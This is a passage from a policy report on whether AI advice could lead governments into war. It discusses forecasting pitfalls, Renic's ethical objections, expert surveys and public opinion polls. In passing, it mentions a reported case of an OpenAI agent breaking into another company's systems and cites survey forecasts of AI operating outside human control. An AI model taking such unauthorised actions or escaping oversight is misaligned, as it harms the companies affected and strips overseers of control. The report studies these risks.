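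Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose there were 100 past blockades, half of them by states that were seriously considering war. In those 50 dangerous cases, the blockaded side sent escorts 40 times, and war followed in 16. It sent none in the other ten, and war followed in six. In the 50 milder cases, it sent escorts ten times, with no wars, and sent none 40 times, with two wars. The risk of war was lower with escorts in both groups. But in total, war followed in 16 of the 50 cases with escorts and eight of the 50 without. A forecast based only on these totals might lead Belmar to believe that escorts double the risk of war.

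A good analyst would allow for the fact that governments send escorts when they are already worried. An AI system could do the same if it knew which cases were dangerous, but that was often unclear even at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved position in the game, change one decision and see what follows, which they can't do with a real crisis.

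In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants the Pentagon to use AI to predict how adversaries would react to American military action. He imagines a model of Chinese decision-making that estimates how Beijing would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 per cent of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. He argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

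The figures are invented to illustrate the idea, and Peters offers no evidence that a system could produce reliable ones. Nobody could check the 10 per cent against a record of similar strikes, because there isn't one. The list of responses might be more useful than the numbers. If the staff hadn't considered an attack on Guam, seeing it listed could lead them to reconsider the strike or protect the base.

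### A colleague who can disagree

AI could also help a government rehearse a crisis and question its own assumptions. A wargame with human players takes weeks to organise, but a model could play Orsia repeatedly in a single night. Belmar's staff could then study what went wrong in the runs that ended in war. The runs would be a source of ideas but a poor guide to how likely each outcome was, because models often give different answers to the same question. The Irregular Warfare Center also warns that repeatedly modelling an unlikely escalation can make it seem normal.

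Scholars hope AI could resist groupthink because it has no career to protect and no colleagues to please. Language models tend to agree with their users, but a government could reduce this problem. It could give the model the evidence without revealing what the leader believes, ask for the best explanation in which Orsia is not planning an attack, and have an official read the answer aloud before ministers give their views. The Carnegie exercise on Taiwan left open whether AI would reduce groupthink or worsen it, and no experiment has yet compared real cabinets, or realistic stand-ins, with and without an AI challenger.

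There is a similar gap in the evidence on checking an adversary's claims. If Orsia announced that its troops were going home, software could compare satellite images of hundreds of barracks and railway yards much faster than analysts could. In February 2022, Western governments correctly disputed Russia's claim that it was withdrawing forces from Ukraine's border. This shows that checking is valuable, but not how much AI would add.

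Governments also hope AI will warn them earlier. In confidential dialogues, experts from the nuclear-weapon states all saw value in AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions, according to *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024). A week's warning of an invasion would give diplomats time to work, but a few extra minutes after a missile launch would not. Governments' hopes for AI are not evidence that its warnings would be reliable.

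### Iraq, step by step

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. An AI adviser could have helped at some of the steps that led to this error and repeated the mistake at others.

The agencies had little direct evidence because UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998. AI could have helped them search that evidence faster, but it could not have recruited sources in Iraq.

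AI might have helped most by checking sources. Much of the reporting on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, known as Curveball, whom German intelligence had questioned. Software that traced each claim to its origin could have shown analysts how many reports depended on him. But if the reports didn't reveal their common source, a model could have counted them as separate confirmations and rated the claim as even more certain than the analysts did.

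The agencies also disagreed about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for enriching uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for something else, such as rockets. An AI adviser could have put the specialists' reasons on the first page of the president's summary. It could just as easily have left them out and reported that most agencies agreed with the CIA.

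The hardest step was interpreting the inspectors' failure to find weapons after they returned to Iraq in November 2002. Suppose an analyst started with a 90 per cent belief that Iraq had weapons. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of finding any that existed, their failure should have cut that belief to 47 per cent. If Iraq hid weapons so well that inspectors had only a 10 per cent chance of finding them, it should have fallen only to 89 per cent. Iraq had deceived inspectors in the 1990s, so a model trained on that history might have used the second assumption, as many analysts did. It could still have helped by showing the president both results and making clear that his conclusion depended on how well he thought Iraq could hide weapons.

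President George W. Bush might not have changed his mind, since weapons were not his only reason for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein. A forecast that the invasion would defeat Iraq's army would have been correct, as Baghdad fell in three weeks, but it would not have covered the years of insurgency and civil war that followed.

### Renic's objection

Neil Renic, who teaches military ethics, thinks AI would encourage leaders to ask the wrong questions in this way. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) starts from the Just War tradition, a body of moral thinking about when war is justified. One of its principles is that a state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success. Another is that a state should avoid limited strikes that are likely to escalate into open war. Both principles seem to call for probabilities, which makes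 it tempting to have a computer estimate them.

Renic admits that people have a dismal record in deciding whether to go to war. They have fought out of revenge, fear and frustration, and have usually overestimated how easily they would win. They can also be too pessimistic about a defender's chances, as in 2022, when many Western and Russian experts expected Ukraine's defences to collapse quickly. He accepts that AI might calm some of these impulses.

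He first questions what a system would predict. Success for Ukraine could mean recovering Crimea, recovering everything Russia has taken since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Data can't determine which of these counts as success. Morale, will and luck also affect wars, and a system that relies mainly on data about tanks and budgets may not account for them.

He worries more that a precise answer will stop leaders from thinking about what they are trying to achieve. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as the enemy body count and underestimated North Vietnam's will to fight. Before NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, an AI system would surely have predicted, correctly, a quick military victory. But Libya later collapsed politically, and slave markets appeared there. Renic thinks leaders need a "tragic sensibility", meaning they accept that force cannot put some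 injustices right and that foresight has limits.

He also fears that people who work with such systems will come to favour action over inaction. He proposes keeping some deliberate "slack" in the process so that officials have time to argue about law, politics and morality, even if this slows them down.

A defender of AI can answer that Vietnam and Libya went wrong without it. Renic shows that numbers can distract leaders, but not that AI would distract them more than the body counts and briefing slides they already have. Using AI could even prompt leaders to ask the questions he wants them to ask. Before the Libya intervention, somebody could have asked a forecaster how likely the country was to have a single working government five years later. The answer might have been poor, because forecasters have been tested mainly on much shorter periods. But just asking would have directed leaders'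 attention beyond the military victory.

Harford's concern is close to Renic's. He compares asking AI for a forecast to having it write an essay, where the person misses out on the thinking that drafting requires. Tetlock and two colleagues have found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, so making predictions may improve people's judgement. Belmar could keep some of this benefit by having ministers write down their own estimates and reasons before they see the AI's.

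### If prediction becomes cheap

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, drew a more hopeful conclusion in the journal *International Security* in 2022. They treat AI as a way to make prediction easier. A decision also requires data and judgement, and by judgement they mean deciding what matters and how much. When prediction becomes easier, good data and good judgement become more valuable, because a prediction is of little use without them. They therefore expect AI to make people more important in war and adversaries to attack the data that AI depends on.

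Suppose Belmar's system predicts that escorts have a 70 per cent chance of reopening the sea lanes and a 10 per cent chance of causing a war, while a protest has a 30 per cent chance of reopening them and a 2 per cent chance of causing a war. Even if every figure is exactly right, the leader still has to judge how bad a war would be compared with how good reopening the lanes would be. Escorts are better if a war would be less than five times as bad as reopening the lanes would be good, and a protest is better if it would be more than five times as bad.

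Events since 2022 have weakened part of the argument. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected AI to do best where data are plentiful and aims are clear, as in logistics, and to struggle with strategy. Today's forecasting systems read the news and reason about one-off political events, much as people do. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), he judged that they were close. Orsia's secret plans will still be missing from the data, but messy data may be less of an obstacle than it was.

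A leader can also ask a model how bad a war would be instead of judging that herself, and the economic argument doesn't rule this out. Judgement can become more valuable while the people who need it become worse at it, as Renic fears.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls one form of this "moral deskilling". Dobos and colleagues explain that, on this view, ethical decision-making is a skill like any other. It involves noticing what matters in a situation, weighing it and acting on the conclusion, and people lose the skill if a machine regularly does this for them.

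Deskilling is a plausible danger for analysts and advisers, who assess foreign governments every week. It is a less direct danger for heads of government, who may decide on war once in a career and have no practised skill to lose, but they depend on advisers who do. People also have to rely on AI to lose skill this way, and trained cadets have relied on it less than many scholars expected. Nobody has yet measured whether years of working with AI make intelligence analysts or ministers worse at judging a crisis without it.

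AI could create the slack Renic wants by doing a day's reading in an hour and leaving ministers the rest of the day to argue. But if the pressure on American analysts to produce reports faster is typical, governments are using the time AI saves to write more reports.

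## What do experts expect?

No known survey has asked experts how likely AI is to lead a government to start a war. Several recent surveys have asked about related topics, such as escalation between the United States and China, AI in nuclear command, or a catastrophe caused by AI. Some respondents advise governments, so their beliefs matter even where little evidence supports them.

### A survey of 111 practitioners

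The closest survey comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 national security professionals, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent had worked or still worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents included retired generals and former White House officials.

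IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and offered $150 to those who finished. All respondents were based in the United States. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supported the survey. It has briefed American officials and members of Congress on AI in nuclear command and control, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*. The funder therefore had a stake in one of the survey's main subjects, though that doesn't mean the answers are wrong.

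When asked which red lines they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm, 70 per cent of respondents said AI should not autonomously start military action that could trigger escalation between states. This is the only item in any of these surveys that directly concerns starting a conflict. More respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons (96 per cent) and to keep AI from autonomously controlling nuclear command systems (89 per cent). Fewer proposed red lines against autonomous cyber operations (67 per cent), autonomous escalation during operations (65 per cent) and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation (56 per cent).

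The survey results do not show why the figure falls from 96 per cent for nuclear use to 70 per cent for starting hostilities. Some respondents may have wanted to allow automated self-defence. Others may have considered a formal red line unnecessary or impossible to enforce.

These answers also concern what states should allow, not what will happen. None of the red lines Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe covers advice from AI. If Belmar's leader attacked Orsia's fleet because a model estimated a 70 per cent chance of invasion, she would cross none of them, because she would have made the decision herself.

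### Speed, advice and China

Sixty-two per cent of respondents said one of their top three dangers of the military's use of AI was that it could speed up operational decisions beyond what human commanders can handle. This danger ranked first, ahead of autonomous lethal weapons and the loss of America's technological lead.

Respondents were more hopeful about AI as an aid to analysts. Seventy-three per cent chose intelligence analysis and early warning as one of the government functions AI could help most, making it the second most common choice. But 51 per cent thought that adversaries' AI-enabled information operations posed a high or critical threat to decisions by national leaders. When asked to rank specific threats of this kind, 55 per cent included AI-generated intelligence products that could influence policy in a crisis.

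On relations with China, 54 per cent said AI would increase the risk of escalation, 7 per cent said it would reduce the risk and 27 per cent were uncertain. The remaining 12 per cent chose "Other", and most of them said the effect would depend on things like how each country used AI and which was ahead. There is no figure for people who thought AI would make no difference, so either nobody gave that answer or the survey did not offer it.

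The question also did not cover how much the risk would increase. Someone who expected it to rise from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who expected it to triple. The result is therefore compatible with the RAND researchers' view that AI probably won't cause a major war directly.

When experts were asked the broader question of how AI would reshape conflict, the largest group, 32 per cent, was unsure. Another 23 per cent expected new conflict between great powers, 19 per cent expected more frequent regional conflicts, and 15 per cent expected no significant change.

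### AI in nuclear command

Forty-two respondents, mostly specialists in defence or in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, answered an optional set of questions about nuclear weapons. Half were concerned about putting current or near-term AI into nuclear command and control, including 29 per cent who thought the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. Only 21 per cent were positive, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views. Even with a random sample, so few answers would leave the 50 per cent figure uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

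The top two risks were a wrong or ambiguous recommendation from an AI system and automation bias under time pressure, each of which 62 per cent of respondents put in their top three. Experiments on military cadets found less automation bias than many scholars had feared, but no experiment has reproduced the few minutes a president would have to decide after a missile warning.

In their written answers, respondents worried more about accidental nuclear use than about a deliberate attack. They described false warnings, corrupted data, and a weaker state whose automatic retaliation system malfunctions. One respondent also mentioned leaders who are too confident that AI can predict an adversary's response. Peters of the Heritage Foundation recommends using AI to make such predictions.

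The experts had some trust in current AI systems for protective functions but very little for command authority, and almost none of them thought the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems. They saw the clearest benefit of AI in checking whether states keep their arms control promises. Some respondents thought they might come to trust software whose steps people can trace but could not trust language models, because nobody would have time to check the output in a crisis.

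About three-quarters of the 42 experts also thought AI would affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, and 72 per cent were at least moderately concerned that competition over AI in nuclear command would intensify an arms race.

It may take a long time to find out what states actually do. An earlier forecasting project, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked whether the United States or China would put a neural network, the kind of software behind most modern AI, into nuclear command before 2028. The answer would depend on what was public by 2038, which allowed ten years for the facts to come out.

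### War between great powers

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts at almost the same time. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026, of which 237 covered every section. CFR recruited respondents from its own members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes. Eighty-four per cent of respondents were based in North America, and 41 per cent of those who gave their age were 65 or older.

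These experts believed that putting AI into military systems creates risks that make conflict between great powers more likely, including loss of control over autonomous systems, faster cyber attacks, and rushed decisions that lead to miscalculation. The last risk is close to the subject of this report because a rushed decision could be a decision to go to war. But in their written summary, Brandt and Segal group it with the other risks and do not report how many respondents agreed or how much more likely they thought war would become.

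For *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, surveyed strategists and professional forecasters from its network about the next ten years. The survey covered conflict in general, as one of several broad topics, so it can show whether experts expect more wars but not whether they think AI will help cause them.

The most detailed forecasts of nuclear war are slightly older. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) questioned 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, with funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045.

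One answer in this study, which was not about AI, is relevant to the fear that AI will find hidden nuclear weapons. When asked to suppose that missile submarines had become easier to detect, the median participant did not change their forecast of the risk of nuclear catastrophe. By contrast, the median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double that risk, and gave such an invasion a 25 per cent chance by 2030.

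These figures allow a rough estimate of how AI could affect the risk of catastrophe by making an ordinary crisis more likely. If an invasion would raise the risk of catastrophe to 10 per cent, and the overall risk is 5 per cent, then the risk without an invasion must be about 3.3 per cent. Suppose AI made leaders overconfident and raised the chance of invasion from 25 to 35 per cent. The overall risk of catastrophe would rise from 5 to about 5.7 per cent, which is a small change in percentage points but amounts to many expected deaths.

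### Loss of control and catastrophe

IST also asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, but a quarter of respondents gave 15 per cent or less and another quarter gave 75 per cent or more. Twenty-six per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050.

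An AI system that escaped control might start a war, but it might also disrupt a power grid or steal money. These answers are therefore weak evidence of how likely AI is to influence a decision to use force.

The Institute for Security and Technology's publicity makes some of the results sound stronger than they are. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), says that 33 per cent of respondents "expected" loss of control within ten years. That figure is the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected it. The press release also says that a majority of experts put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. That majority is 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents.

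The Forecasting Research Institute, which also helped with IST's survey, runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel answered questions about major AI risks between 19 May and 10 June 2026, having already covered security and geopolitics. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

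Participants most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyber attacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. A mistaken boarding of a Chinese ship that led to 50 deaths might well have counted as one, but so would a faulty water-treatment system.

The panel also considered a much larger disaster, in which AI causes more than a tenth of the world's population to die within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5 per cent if it is rapid. These figures aren't comparable with IST's, because a tenth of humanity is about 80 times as many people as 10 million.

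All three surveys from spring and summer 2026 predate some important news. At the launch of IST's report, Tkeshelashvili noted that its survey had closed just before the public learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). *TIME* had also not yet published its story about Trump and Grok. Experts might now be more worried about loss of control, or about leaders who consult chatbots.

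### Specialists and skilled forecasters

Specialists know more about their subject, while superforecasters have better records at prediction. A few questions went to both groups:

| Question | Specialists (median) | Superforecasters (median) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045 | 5% | 1% | Williams and colleagues |
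| Violent conflict breaks out between Russia and NATO | 5% | 1.8% | Williams and colleagues |
| Nuclear weapons reduce the human population by at least 10% by 2050 (asked in 2022) | 3.4% | 1.8% | Williams and colleagues |

Nuclear specialists gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did, but AI experts gave a slightly lower one. The size of the event may explain this difference better than its subject does. A single bad accident can kill 50 people, but killing 10 million would require many safeguards to fail at once. Superforecasters seem to think moderate disasters are likely and enormous ones are rare.

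The public differed from both groups. Its median was 35 per cent for the AI event, far below the experts', but 10 per cent for the nuclear catastrophe, twice the experts' figure.

It is hard to say which group is right about nuclear war. People who think it likely may be more inclined to study it for a living, which would raise the experts' average forecast. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions about the next year or two. Waiting until 2045 will hardly help, because the experts gave a 95 per cent chance of no catastrophe by then and the superforecasters 99 per cent, so that outcome would barely favour either group.

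An older forecast is similarly hard to check. In a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, the median estimate was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but the forecast had implied an 80 per cent chance of that outcome.

The two groups agreed more about what would help. Both favoured a secure network for leaders of nuclear-armed states to talk in a crisis, and reviews in which each state looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident. Experts thought the network would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25 per cent, and superforecasters thought 15 per cent. Neither group thought the network was likely to be adopted.

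### Where experts agree and divide

Experts agree most strongly that machines should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. This red line drew the most support in IST's survey, and several governments have made pledges consistent with it. Such broad agreement is reassuring about the most extreme form of delegation, but not about the use of AI to advise the people who decide.

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a disaster, with figures for loss of control ranging from 15 to 75 per cent. They also emphasise different mechanisms. IST's respondents worried most about decisions moving too fast for commanders, while its nuclear specialists worried most about bad advice and people trusting it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel worried most about infrastructure and cyber attacks. These differences arise partly because the surveys offered different lists of answers.

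Opinion is also split on whether AI will do more good than harm. IST's nuclear specialists leaned towards harm, but half of them were neutral or positive. In the wider survey, many respondents hoped AI would help prevent wars by giving earlier warning, while a vocal minority thought its main value was in keeping the United States ahead of its rivals.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say this last division follows respondents' professional backgrounds, but give no figures for each profession. By contrast, Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals in their forecasts of AI's progress and its effects on society. But people who agree about how capable AI will be could still disagree about what it would do in a crisis.

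In the CFR survey, 61 per cent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected the most advanced AI to remain in few hands, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or older. CFR did not publish a breakdown by age for its question about war. None of these surveys can show whether experts' answers differ by nationality, because too few respondents came from China or Russia, whose leaders would also make decisions in the crises these experts fear.

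## What does the public accept?

Pollsters have often asked people about military AI, but none is known to have asked if a government should use AI to help it decide whether to go to war. Most questions are about weapons and killing once a war has begun. A few are about AI that analyses intelligence or plans strategy, and one is about a hypothetical scenario in which AI is in charge of the world's largest armed forces.

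### Six uses in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the widest of these surveys. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 adults online in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026.

Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three did not involve killing: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that jam enemy communications. The others were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. In all six, the fighting seems to have already started.

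The table shows average ratings for three of the uses. The last column shows, also on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | Analyse satellite images | Suggest attack options | Destroy enemy units without human intervention | "Never" without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
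| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

The autonomous system got the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. Every other use averaged at least 4 in every country.

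The last two columns are hard to reconcile. Americans agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions by themselves, but on average they leaned slightly towards accepting a system that does so. The question called it a *defence* system, so some may have pictured something like a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Others may believe in the principle but make an exception for enemy soldiers.

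The averages also leave out people who gave no rating. The share who said they could not assess the uses ranged from 6.6 per cent in China to 28.5 per cent in France, and people who rated none of the uses tended to object more strongly to lethal autonomy. In France, 326 of the 1,000 respondents did not rate the autonomous system. If they had given it an average of 3, the French average would have fallen from 4.42 to 3.96.

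### Why worry about AI goes with support

Opinions about AI in general predicted support for military AI better than anything else Jungherr and colleagues measured. Other things being equal, people who rated AI's benefits to society two points higher also rated its military uses about 0.9 points higher. A two-point difference in hawkishness, or willingness to use military force, was associated with a difference of about 0.3 points. Moral objections to lethal autonomy lowered ratings of the autonomous system but made almost no difference to the average rating across all six uses.

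Each extra point of perceived risk from AI went with 0.10 points more support. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who see AI as dangerous to be less supportive. They suggest that these people may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it. Or a high risk score may simply mean that someone thinks AI is important.

Some people may also give high ratings to almost any statement. In Taiwan, respondents on average agreed both that their country should do everything it can, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (5.31) and that military force is never justified (5.48). People who answer like this would give high ratings to statements about both AI's risks and its military uses, which could produce a link as small as this one even if worry has no effect on support.

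### A human to make the final decision

American polls show large majorities for human control. On 25 February 2026, three days before the attack on Iran, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79 per cent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans. Seventy-five per cent said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

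Morning Consult polled another 2,200 adults between 6 and 8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. In the group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75 per cent agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. But 29 per cent seemed willing to let AI weapons "decide on their own when to take a human life in war", while 57 per cent were not.

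These results conflict less than they appear to. Because 75 and 29 add up to 104, at least 4 per cent of respondents must have given both answers, but the overlap need not be much larger. The quarter of respondents who disagreed with the first statement or were unsure could account for most of the 29 per cent. The second question was also badly designed. It asked "Do you believe…?" but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which may have confused some people.

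Neither poll included a question about where the human should get their information, so a leader who followed a model's advice to attack would still meet the condition that 79 per cent of Americans set.

### What happens when a rival goes first

Between 25 April and 5 May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report that 48 per cent were opposed and 39 per cent in favour. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent opposed. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that strong support rose by 13 points to 25 per cent. An earlier survey by Brookings, a research organisation, also found that support rose if adversaries were developing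 AI for war.

Rival countries were already working on military AI in 2025, so the supposition was not far from the truth. Many respondents probably had not thought about rivals until Gallup mentioned them. A government could therefore easily win some public backing for military AI by mentioning rivals.

Rivalry with other countries seems to matter less when people set priorities. In a later AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with countries such as China (Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

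The ITIF survey shows how the same opinions can produce opposite headlines. When asked about AI-controlled weapons, 21 per cent wanted the United States to develop and deploy them, while 49 per cent wanted it to research them without deploying them. Yet 71 per cent agreed that the country should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies, even if it chose not to deploy them. This is roughly the sum of the other two figures, so few people need to have changed their minds between questions.

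Public support also depends on a weapon's purpose. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 American experiment in which 61 per cent supported autonomous weapons that would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives. Support was 41 per cent when the weapons were for attack and worked no better. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* warns that many such experiments use "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. In most wars between states, the public would find the enemy more sympathetic than terrorists.

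### Advice about facts and advice about right and wrong

The evidence on whether the public accepts AI in intelligence analysis, the most common way AI indirectly influences decisions about war, is mixed. In the nine-country survey, Americans rated the analysis of satellite images higher than any other use. But CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports some scepticism about the military using AI to analyse military and intelligence data. YouGov questioned 2,500 American adults for that poll between 16 and 19 March. People who would not want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose this military use.

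The war with Iran may have made Americans warier between the two surveys. The questions also covered different tasks, and finding supply routes in a photograph is narrower and more obviously useful than analysing "intelligence data". Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll conducted a few days later, found 45 per cent of Americans in favour of using AI in surveillance for security purposes and 44 per cent against. On letting the military use AI to select targets, 51 per cent were opposed and 36 per cent in favour.

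Gallup asked whether AI would improve or reduce the quality of several military activities, a question closer to the work of an adviser. More people expected AI to improve intelligence analysis and threat detection than to worsen them, but opinion was more divided on military strategy. Between 20 and 32 per cent said they did not know, depending on the activity.

People may trust AI more with facts than with moral choices. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult US citizens between 31 March and 2 April. Forty-seven per cent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, while 23 per cent trusted it that much to make ethical decisions. Many people might therefore let a model estimate the chance that Orsia will invade but not let it decide whether that chance justifies a war.

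These figures also depend on the answers offered. When YouGov (2026) asked about ethical decisions again in late July, only 11 per cent said they trusted AI to make them and 73 per cent said they did not. The April poll let people choose "a fair amount" or "not much", while the July results give only those who trust AI and those who do not. Someone with a little trust may have counted as trusting in April but not in July. Trust may also have fallen between the two polls, and the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

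Surveys about civilian life better show how much people object to advice itself. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 34 per cent of adults would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, while fewer than 10 per cent would let it make that call unsupervised. Advice was much more acceptable than final authority, but still lacked majority support. Better performance might not persuade people to give up human control. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81 per cent still wanted both the AI and a human, and only 3 per cent wanted to rely on the AI alone.

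What people tell pollsters may also differ from what they do. In the aircraft task that Kahn and colleagues studied, members of the public followed wrong AI advice more often than cadets did.

A pollster could directly test how the public responds to AI advice about war by describing a crisis like the blockade to two groups. One group would read that the leader attacked after intelligence officers put the chance of invasion at 70 per cent, and the other that an AI system gave the same figure. If about half of the first group approved of the attack, the pollster would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference in approval. An ordinary polling budget could cover a survey of that size.

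### An AI in charge of every army

Only one of these polls involves giving AI the power to decide whether countries fight, and its question is odd. Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely American voters under 40 between 31 October and 2 November 2025 for the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the full wording. The pollster first told respondents that conflicts were raging around the world, including in Ukraine, then asked whether, if AI kept improving, they would support giving an advanced system control of all the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war. Thirty-five per cent said yes and 56 per cent said no, including 40 per cent who were strongly opposed.

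The wording leads respondents towards yes because it mentions a problem, better technology and a humane purpose, but nothing that could go wrong. Two earlier questions had also reminded people that many Americans were unhappy with their politicians, the Constitution and the Supreme Court. The 56 per cent who said no despite this may be the more informative figure.

A yes answer is also weak evidence that someone would let AI take their own country to war. If one system controlled both Belmar's forces and Orsia's, neither government could use its forces to attack the other. Someone could support that as a plan for world peace but be horrified if Belmar alone gave an AI control of its navy.

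Support was higher among voters aged 18 to 24 (40 per cent) and conservatives (49 per cent), according to The Washington Times (2025). Robert Wyllie, a political scientist the newspaper consulted, thought the results reflected young people's dissatisfaction with human government more than faith in technology.

Other polls fit his view. In Quinnipiac's poll, the youngest adults opposed the military's use of AI to select targets by 69 to 24 per cent, a much larger margin than among all adults. But in YouGov's July poll, people under 30 were twice as likely as the average adult to trust AI's ethical decisions, though only 22 per cent did. Some young people may distrust the military more than the AI.

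### Can voters restrain a secret decision?

Jungherr and colleagues expect public opinion to restrain some government uses of AI more than others, and fully autonomous lethal force most of all. A leader could please most voters by promising never to let a machine start a war, while still asking a chatbot for advice in every crisis.

Voters cannot object to uses of AI they have not heard of. In a September 2026 survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, only 8 per cent of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran, and about four in ten had heard nothing, according to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here—we’re using it in Iran* (2026). Awareness was this low even though the defence secretary had been promoting military AI in public. People are even less likely to learn of a leader's private conversation with a chatbot. *TIME* revealed Trump's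 reported questions to Grok about Venezuela almost nine months after American forces had seized Maduro.

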